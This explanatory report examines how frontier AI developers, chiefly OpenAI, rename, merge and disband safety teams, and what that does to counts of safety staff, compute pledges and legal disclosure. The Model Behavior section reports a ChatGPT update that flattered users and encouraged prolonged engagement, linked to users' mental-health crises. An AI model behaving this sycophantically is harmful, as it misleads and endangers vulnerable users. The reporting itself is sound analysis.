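# Renamed and merged safety teams at frontier AI developers, and what they do to counts of safety staff

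## Safety teams at frontier AI developers and three ways to count them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. All five employ people to keep their models from doing harm. Some of these people belong to a dedicated safety team, a unit with its own name, leader and staff whose stated job is safety. Others do embedded safety work, which means they spend all or part of their time on safety within research, product or policy units. Companies often move people between the two arrangements, and they also rename, split and merge the dedicated teams.

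Outsiders follow these moves partly because they have little other information. The size of a company's safety staff is a rough sign of how much effort it puts into safety compared with building stronger models. The columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and called her staffing figures a rough estimate. Any such estimate depends on what work the companies call safety and which teams they assign it to.

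### What the teams do

Safety work falls into five broad kinds. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could escape its developer's control. Behaviour specialists write the rules for how a model should respond, such as which requests it should refuse, and help train the model to follow them. Product reviewers check features for unfairness, privacy problems and likely abuse before customers get them. Misuse-prevention staff watch live services for fraud, attacks and other harmful use, build filters and close accounts.

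The distinction between safety work and other work is unclear. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two honest managers could disagree about whether an engineer who does this training works on safety.

A company may call any of this safety, alignment, preparedness, responsibility or trust and safety. "Responsible AI" usually covers fairness, privacy, transparency and misuse, and only sometimes the most severe risks. "Trust and safety" is an older term from social media, where it mostly means policing what users post. The labels have no common definition, even where the companies are doing much the same thing. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and finds that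 all three have a similar structure. Their terms differ, however. Anthropic monitors its models for "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind for "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI for "High" or "Critical" capabilities in "Tracked Categories". If the three companies have no shared term for the point at which a model becomes dangerous, their safety headcounts are unlikely to measure the same thing.

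An industry body might eventually settle some of these terms. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, September 2026) reported that the three companies planned their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Whether any law requires a figure

None of the main frontier AI laws in force in 2026 requires developers to publish how many safety staff they have, though some come closer to requiring it than others.

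Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an overview from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only California's was in force during 2026. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" for carrying out the others. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including its release date and a summary of the risk assessments. Neither document has to include a staff count.

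California law requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This can help people track reorganisations, but only those that affect teams named in the framework. For example, if a framework names the team that reviews models before release, abolishing that team could require the developer to publish a revised version.

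New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act adds a disclosure statement in which a large developer lists its business names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. That list doesn't include staff either, but a new state office will be able to add reporting requirements by regulation.

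An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The law firm takes this to mean that auditors will check whether the people in charge have enough authority and resources. The public could learn more from such audits than from a headcount, though companies may redact the published audits. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

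The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. A company can follow the EU's Code of Practice or show compliance in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code, reproduced on the same site, has more to do with staffing than any of the American laws. Management must oversee the allocation of human resources "appropriate for the systemic risks" of the models, and teams that run evaluations must have "adequate staffing". A signatory must also describe the resources it gives to its internal evaluation teams in a Model Report, which goes to the EU's AI Office and reaches the public only in summary, if at all. A thorough company might well include a number, but the Code does not require one, and this duty covers only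 the people who test models.

Some laws require companies to report staffing for related kinds of work. The EU's Digital Services Act, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires very large online platforms to report the human resources they dedicate to content moderation in the Union, broken down by official language. Very large services report twice a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Google and Meta own such platforms and so must count their moderators, but these moderators review users' posts and may have no role in testing or training AI models.

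This system now partly covers OpenAI. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with compliance due by January 2027. The staffing clause mentions platforms but not search engines, so as worded it does not require OpenAI to report even a count of its moderation staff.

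Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has shown that a regulator can get information about companies' safety staffing by asking for it. It can send companies legally enforceable notices and publish summaries of their replies, as its *Responses to transparency notices* (2026) sets out. In October 2025 it sent notices to four makers of AI companion apps, none of them a frontier developer. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists the four as Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety reported that Chub AI and Nomi said they had no dedicated trust and safety staff.

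### Five things a reorganisation can change

When a company reorganises a safety team, it can change any of these:

- the name of the team;
- the reporting line, which is the chain of managers the team answers to;
- the remit, or the risks and products the team is responsible for;
- the people, meaning who does the work, how many they are and how much of their time it gets;
- the authority over releases, which may be a power to delay or stop a model or only a right to give advice.

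A company can change a safety team's name, members or reporting line separately. A team may keep its name while half its members leave, or lose its name while the same people continue the same work. A new reporting line may make no difference for months, until a manager with a launch date has to decide whether to give the team another two weeks for testing. Reporting lines evidently matter under the EU's Code. In the arrangement it treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors systemic risk at a large company must not also run research or product development.

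Outsiders usually see only a team's name and reporting line, which companies announce or employees describe to reporters. In July 2026, for example, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace OpenAI's head of safety. That is a clear change of reporting line, but it does not show whether anyone on the safety teams began doing different work.

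A dispute the following month showed how little outsiders can see beyond that. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, yet both accounts described much the same arrangement, with separate leaders for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, which it had not made public before. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, although the team's former head had moved to a narrower subject. It was least clear who had authority over releases. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability, and TNW noted that the company had not said who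 made that decision.

### Team count, task count and contributor count

"How many people work on safety?" has at least three correct answers at any large developer.

The team count is the number of people in units whose name or stated purpose is safety. The task count is the time people in any unit spend on safety work, measured in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their time on safety work count as one FTE. The contributor count is the number of people who do any safety work, however little time they spend on it.

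Let *s* be the share of a person's working time spent on safety, from 0 to 1. The task count is the sum of *s* over all staff, and the contributor count is the number of staff for whom *s* is above zero. The contributor count is therefore at least as large as the task count, and it will be far larger in a company where many people spend an hour a week on safety. The team count depends only on where each person sits in the organisation chart, not on *s*.

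Suppose ten people work full time on a safety team and nobody else in the company does safety work. The company then moves all ten into a product group and drops the team's name. The table gives the counts before the move and after three versions of the move.

| Situation | Team count | Task count (FTE) | Contributor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After it, if all ten keep doing their old work | 0 | 10 | 10 |
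| After it, if each of the ten gives half their time to product features | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| After it, if the ten give half their time to features and twenty product engineers each give a tenth of theirs to safety | 0 | 7 | 30 |

The team count falls by ten in every version, including the one in which the work has not changed. In the last version, the time spent on safety drops by 30%. The company could still truthfully announce that three times as many people now work on safety, and a critic could truthfully cite the new organisation chart to say that no one is left on the safety team.

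The team count can also rise through reclassification, a change in what the company counts as safety with no change in the work done. For example, a company might start to list its existing fraud investigators under "safety". This creates a break in the series, a point before and after which the figures are counted differently. Statisticians can join such figures if both measures are known for at least one date.

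The task count is closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to get because it requires time records or managers' estimates from inside the company. It also gives an hour from a new recruit the same weight as an hour from the person who can halt a release. The team count is cruder, but an outsider has some chance of checking it, and it does show how many people have a boss whose own job is safety. The contributor count is the easiest to inflate, and a company that publishes one discloses very little unless it also says how much time each person gives.

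The research group Epoch AI maintains a database that includes AI companies' total staff and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, but its overview page, *Leading AI companies*, lists no series for safety staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, uses a substitute, the safety share of the companies' published research. Its author warns that this may have little to do with the share of effort that goes to safety. A commenter on the post gave the reason that the companies rarely publish research that would improve the most capable models, while many still publish safety work. If so, the published record would overstate safety's share of all their research.

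When a safety team disappears from the organisation chart, an outsider can infer that the team count fell, but not whether the task count fell, rose or stayed the same. Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between a firm's formal structure and what the firm does. Safety work can continue after its team is dissolved, and a team that remains on the chart may have lost its influence years earlier. To infer more, an outsider needs to find out where the team's members went, whether a named person took over each of their duties, whether the tests and research continued, and who can now hold back a model's release.

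## OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, 2023 to 2024

In 2024 OpenAI closed two teams that outsiders usually counted as safety teams. Superalignment lasted ten months and did technical research on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. AGI Readiness, which closed in October, advised on policy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people can.) The remaining staff of both teams were to join other parts of the company.

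### The founding of Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The main alignment technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected people to lose that ability once AI became much smarter than they are, which they thought could happen within the decade.

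The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then run it on a very large scale. It first had to find a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge, using other AI systems to help judge them. It then had to check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. The team had four years to do this, and its leaders admitted that they might not succeed.

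AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported a tweet in which Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new Superalignment team. For those researchers, mainly the team's name and remit changed, so counting them as additions to OpenAI's safety staff would count them twice.

OpenAI also kept a lot of related work outside the team. It wrote that Superalignment was in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and other risks. This division mattered a year later, when the company had to explain who was supposed to get the computing power it had promised.

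### What the 20% pledge covered

AI researchers need compute (processing power from specialised chips) to test their ideas on large models. A team without it can do little more than theory, so OpenAI's promise of compute was a stronger sign of commitment than the team's size.

OpenAI worded its compute promise in two ways in the announcement. Straight after introducing the team at the top, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would spend the 20% "over the next four years" on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" for solving that problem, but expected many other teams to contribute.

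Both versions of the pledge based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge was worth 20 units in total, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. If the company had 400 units to use in the fourth year, that year's 5 units would be 1.25% of its compute. A reader who remembered only the 20% figure would have expected 80 units that year.

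Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who knew the team's work and said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20% figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth.

It was also unclear who would receive the compute. "This effort" seems to mean the new team, while "the problem of superintelligence alignment" could include anyone at OpenAI who worked on that problem. Neither phrase obviously includes work on the safety of current products, which OpenAI treated as separate in the same announcement.

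### The end of the team in May 2024

Superalignment probably lost Sutskever, one of its two leaders, long before it closed. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the removal and left the board. Some reports said he co-led Superalignment remotely after that, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no role in directing it. If they were right, the organisation chart listed him as co-leader for about six months after he had stopped leading the team.

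Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned shortly afterwards. On Friday 17 May, Leike gave his reasons on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's "core priorities", and thought it should put more effort into safety measures for AI that might be more capable than people. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement about compute carries more weight than the one about products, because it is a first-hand report on something he was responsible for. The remark about products is a departing manager's opinion of his employer, and others at OpenAI disagreed.

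OpenAI presented the closure as a merger. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Daily Maverick's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), which republished the Bloomberg story. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) added that, by the company's account, the change had begun "weeks ago", before either leader resigned. Kahn instead reported that after Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had started planning the merger, or had moved a few people, earlier in the spring, but the merger can't have got very far if about 25 people were still on the team in mid-May.

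On Saturday 18 May Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in a joint post. They accepted that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", as Quartz quoted them, and called for rigorous testing and a "harmony of safety and capabilities". Brockman also said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Kahn took the post to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was building much more than theoretical ways to make later ones safe. That would change the remit of its safety work, since OpenAI had founded Superalignment to work on systems that did not exist yet.

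There is a reasonable case for merging such teams. Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set the two groups against each other. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. According to Axios, critics of such mergers say a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a say in decisions. Superalignment does not fit this argument well, because it was a dedicated team headed by a co-founder and, by its members' account, still could not get the chips it asked for.

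Ten days after Leike's post, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) misleadingly described it as a new team under Altman "with the same charge" as the old one. The committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, and it advised the full board on critical safety decisions. Several senior staff also joined it, according to the newsletter Obsolete. It had a more direct route to decisions about company projects than Superalignment had, but it wasn't a research group and could not take over the team's experiments. Altman had left the committee by September, when the board member Zico Kolter became its chair.

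### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects. The sources said that senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

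The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the boardroom fight of November 2023, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the shortage did date from the summer of 2023, it can't have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote that November.

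The sources had an understandable reason to stay anonymous, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticised the company could lose their vested equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. OODA Loop relayed a similar complaint from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. Two insiders spoke under their own names, Leike and William Saunders (2024), who had also worked on the team. Saunders told a US Senate hearing that both leaders and many of the main researchers had quit after a struggle for resources.

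It is well established that the team asked for compute and did not get it, but it is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The pledge covers four years, ending in July 2027. Spread evenly over that period, the 20% would have come to a little over 4% of the July 2023 total by the time the team closed. Kahn's sources gave no figure for what the team did receive, and a schedule that left most of the compute to the final year would have allowed almost nothing by then. Still, the company can hardly have kept to the spirit of its promise when it had called the team its main bet, turned down the team's requests, and then closed the team.

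OpenAI later described the pledge differently. On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether and how the company would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research. The senators had already dropped the 2023 cut-off and widened the subject from superintelligence to AI safety in general. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would honour the commitment over multiple years, according to NDTV (2024). The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

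In its announcement the previous July, OpenAI promised the 20% of compute to superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current models as separate work. Under Altman's later wording, the chips that OpenAI used to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice could count towards the 20%, even if OpenAI had been using them for that all along. This reclassifies compute instead of staff, and it makes the target easier to reach without any new safety work. NDTV reported no figure from either man for how much compute OpenAI had used towards the target so far.

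### Who left, who moved and where the research went

Reports of an "exodus" from OpenAI tended to mix people who left the company with people who only changed teams. The table separates the two groups as far as possible using the reports by Bloomberg, Kahn, Obsolete and Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

| People | What happened to them in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Left in May; Leike joined Anthropic |
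| Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov | Lost their jobs before May; Izmailov had already moved off the team |
| About 25 remaining members of Superalignment | Moved to other teams at OpenAI in May |
| John Schulman | Took charge of alignment research in May; left for Anthropic in August |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov | Had left by late August |
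| Lilian Weng, a head of safety outside Superalignment | Left in November |

The rows may overlap, because some of the seven researchers who had left by August may have been among the 25 whom OpenAI reassigned in May. If so, a journalist who looked only in May would have recorded them as staying. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman that some of the reassigned staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

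Schulman, another co-founder, became the scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work but left about three months later. OpenAI did not announce a new name for the work, which from then on was done by people in several groups, with a senior researcher in charge. In September the company set up a small Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web later called Superalignment's successor, although its purpose was to promote the company's mission.

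In December 2023, before it was closed, the team published its best-known result, from experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors, so researchers could study how people might supervise AI smarter than themselves before such AI existed. Kahn's source said that a lack of compute held back the more ambitious ideas. In June 2024 OpenAI published a study of how to find recognisable concepts inside its GPT-4 model. Sutskever and Leike were listed as authors, although both had left. Research papers come out months after the work, so a steady flow of them in the summer of 2024 couldn't show that the work was continuing.

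Some of the research continued at Anthropic, a competitor. When Leike joined in May, he announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission." Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, thought his new role sounded almost identical to the old one. It included using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and automating alignment research, both central to the team's 2023 plan. His move reduced OpenAI's count by one but did not necessarily change the industry total.

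### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024 Kokotajlo gave the first widely reported figure for the losses. He told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, a fall of about 47%. He attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" over the year, not to a coordinated walkout. He couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to deal with it.

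What Kokotajlo's figure covers depends on what he meant by AGI safety. In the article, Goldman defines it as methods of keeping any later AGI system from becoming a "catastrophic or even existential danger", while Kokotajlo himself spoke of people "primarily focused on thinking about AGI safety and preparedness". Under either wording, the figure excludes most people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products, and Goldman noted that there were certainly other people doing that work. Kokotajlo seems to have counted people by their main subject, whatever team they were on, so his figure is closer to a count by task than a count by team, but it covers only one part of safety work.

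Kokotajlo had no official records to go on. He had resigned in April, four months before the interview, though he still had friends working on AGI safety at the company. Other reports allow a rough check of his numbers. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov bring the total to 14, which is the difference between 30 and 16. He may have had other people in mind, but departures from the company are enough to explain the whole fall, without counting anyone who only changed teams.

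Kokotajlo's starting figure is harder to reconcile with Kahn's. Superalignment's two leaders, the 25 people still on the team in May and the three members who had left earlier add up to about 30, so his figure could not also include Schulman, Kokotajlo himself or anyone on OpenAI's Preparedness team. Either Kokotajlo did not count everyone on Superalignment or one of the two figures is imprecise. The scale of the loss is believable, but I would not rely on the exact percentage.

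OpenAI did not comment until the day after publication, when a spokesperson said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. As Goldman reported it, the spokesperson neither disputed the estimate nor offered another number. Some prominent researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, would not have minded the fall, because they thought that people in AI safety exaggerated the threat to humanity. Goldman answered that AGI safety researchers had also produced some of the most effective ways of controlling the models already in use.

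By October, Fortune (2024), which had published Kokotajlo's figures, was reporting that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August. His estimate covered only people working on AGI safety, a much smaller group, so it does not support the broader claim.

### AGI Readiness

The closure of AGI Readiness prompted that article. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that the company was disbanding the team. According to Quartz, the team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for more powerful AI. According to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*, it also advised the company on how to handle such systems and their effects on society. Brundage's idea of readiness, quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, was "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern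 increasingly capable AI systems". He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready by that standard.

Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI gave no reason for closing the team. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, it wished him well and said it was confident he would improve policymaking in industry and government. Neither he nor the company appears to have said how many people worked for him, so outsiders cannot tell how much the closure reduced the team count.

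It is also debatable whether they belonged in that count. The press treated them as safety staff. NBC DFW's report, which came from CNBC, called AGI Readiness another safety team, and Rafieyan's article was headlined *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, although it introduced the man as a senior policy adviser. Goldman's definition from two months earlier would have excluded most of the team, because policy advice is not a technique for controlling an AI system. But Kokotajlo, whose estimate she was reporting, had been a governance researcher himself. Adding AGI Readiness to his figure of 16 might therefore count some people twice, and leaving it out might miss others.

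Brundage said that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others would join various teams. The economists may well have kept the same projects and only changed managers. In July 2023 OpenAI had named economic disruption as one of the AI risks it was working to understand and reduce. By that description their research was still part of the company's work on AI risks, but few people counting safety staff would look for it in an economics department.

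## OpenAI's Model Behavior team and its move into post-training, 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI merged Model Behavior, a team of roughly 14 researchers, into a larger research group. The team shaped how ChatGPT talks to people, including how warm it is, how readily it agrees with them and how it handles politics. Its name did not mention safety, and much of its work made the product more pleasant to use. But it also worked on ChatGPT's tendency to agree too readily with users, which reporters and plaintiffs have linked to serious harm. This mix makes its members harder to classify in a count of safety staff than those of Superalignment or even AGI Readiness.

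### What the team worked on

OpenAI's Model Behavior team worked on reducing sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), the team also worked on political bias and on OpenAI's position on AI consciousness, and it contributed to every OpenAI model from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

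Joanne Jang founded and led the team. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025), she wrote that ChatGPT should be warm by default without trying to form emotional bonds, so OpenAI did not want to give it a backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death. If a user asked whether ChatGPT was conscious, it was supposed to treat the question as open, though she admitted that it often just said no. Choices like these set the style of a consumer product and may also keep lonely people from becoming dependent on it.

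In the best-documented case of the team raising a concern, the company overruled it. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It tested a handful of candidates on some of its users, who preferred the answers of one that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior then ran a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, reported that the team thought HH felt off because it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released HH anyway on 25 April. Users complained at once, and three days later the company began to withdraw it.

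In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model slightly off and that launching it was "the wrong call", but said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Perhaps the team discussed sycophancy there, but only a vaguer complaint about tone reached the people who decided on the launch. Either way, the team could advise against a launch but had no power to stop it.

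Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and Altman had already called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Such cases can't show how many would have fallen ill anyway.

### The August memo

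The public account of the merger comes from TechCrunch, which saw a memo that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, sent to staff in August. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes to TechCrunch, and TechBriefly repeated TechCrunch's report. The figure of 14 is approximate, and the reasons for the merger are those OpenAI gave.

Chen told staff that a model's personality had become a critical part of its development, so the people who worked on personality should be closer to core model development. The team joined Post Training, which improves models after their initial training, and began reporting to its leader, Max Schwarzer. Jang moved to a new research team, OAI Labs, to invent and prototype "new interfaces for how people collaborate with AI", and would report to Chen.

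Both managers left OpenAI within a year of the memo. Schwarzer, who had taken over the team, announced in March 2026 that he was leaving to do research at Anthropic, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). By July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* listed him and Jang, who had built the team, among the leaders who had left that year.

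### Fourteen, a fraction or zero

Reducing sycophancy is safety work if the aim is to keep a chatbot from encouraging someone's delusions. It is also ordinary product work, because customers are better served by a model that tells them when their business plan is bad. A researcher can run one experiment for both reasons, so even accurate time records would not settle how to classify it. The team's history makes classification harder, because over several years it had turned ChatGPT from a cautious, robotic assistant into a warm and friendly one. Some of that work may have added to the emotional attachment that the team later tried to limit.

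OpenAI changed how it classified behaviour problems in the spring of 2025. In its post on the April update, it admitted that it had reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it already tracked, and promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, "like we do other safety risks". Someone who took that wording literally could have added 14 people to OpenAI's safety staff in May, although OpenAI had hired nobody, and removed them in August, when the only reported departure from the team was Jang's.

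The table shows the results of four counting rules for the same 14 people, assuming that each spends 40% of their time on sycophancy and emotional dependence and that the merger doesn't change their work. The 40% figure is invented for the example.

| Who or what counts as safety | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| People in units with "safety" in the name | 0 | 0 |
| People in units whose stated purpose includes preventing harmful behaviour | 14 | 0 |
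| Time spent on sycophancy and emotional dependence | 5.6 FTE | 5.6 FTE |
| Everyone who does any of that work | 14 | 14 |

The fraction depends on the assumed share of time. At 10% the team would come to 1.4 FTE, and at 80% to 11.2.

Political bias raises the same difficulty, though there is some evidence that this work continued. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, two months after the memo, describes a test of about 500 questions. The questions cover 100 topics, with five versions for each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the answering model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI said the test took months of effort, so work on it probably began before the merger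 or soon after. The company did not name the team responsible, so an outsider cannot tell whether the former Model Behavior staff built it. It is also debatable whether work on bias would make them safety staff, although OpenAI listed bias among the risks of its then-current models in 2023.

### How OpenAI advertises the work in 2026

OpenAI still used part of the team's name after the merger. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, was for a "Personality & Model Behavior team" in post-training, within a wider group called Personal AGI. The team studies how individual users want ChatGPT to behave and builds models that feel tailored to each user. OpenAI wanted candidates with a passion for "product-driven research" and listed no safety duties for the role.

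OpenAI advertised a similar job, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, working on its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. The recruit would make agents "exceptional collaborators" by turning judgements about their behaviour into tests, training data and reward signals, and may also study which behaviours create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes". Outside the standard paragraphs about the company, the advert mentions safety once, and presents it as a limit that other people set. Candidates should be able to work effectively with researchers, engineers, designers, several other groups "and safety boundaries".

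Job advertisements are a poor guide to the work people actually do. OpenAI also wanted agents that handle disagreement honestly, which is a large part of reducing sycophancy. The team's earlier work may well continue under this job description, but a count of safety staff based on job advertisements would not include the post.

### Who writes the rules for model behaviour

Model Policy, a team in a different part of the company, writes the rules for how a model should respond to sensitive subjects such as nerve agents or suicide, and helps build those rules into training and testing. Jang described her job in 2025 as leading "model behavior & policy", so the two kinds of work were once closer together, at least in her title.

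The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone founded Model Policy and spent her last year at OpenAI leading research on how models should respond to users who are in distress or emotionally dependent on them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported in November 2025, citing Wired, that she would leave at the end of the year. She went to Anthropic, where she reports to Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment.

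Her team, Model Policy, continued after she left. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a 2026 job advertisement, placed it within Safety Systems, the company's main safety department, as did *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk*, a posting from May 2026. The team mainly covered catastrophic risk, mental health, teenagers' safety and the safety of models that handle images and sound as well as text. It presumably answers to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The rules for how ChatGPT should respond to a suicidal teenager therefore come from a department with "safety" in its name, while much of the tone of the response comes from post-training. A count of safety staff by team name would include the people who write those rules but leave out the people in post-training who shape the tone.

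OpenAI also has a general rulebook, the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). It covers honesty and risky situations as well as personality and style. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published on the company's alignment research blog, presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. Work on behaviour therefore takes place in at least two departments under the same rulebook.

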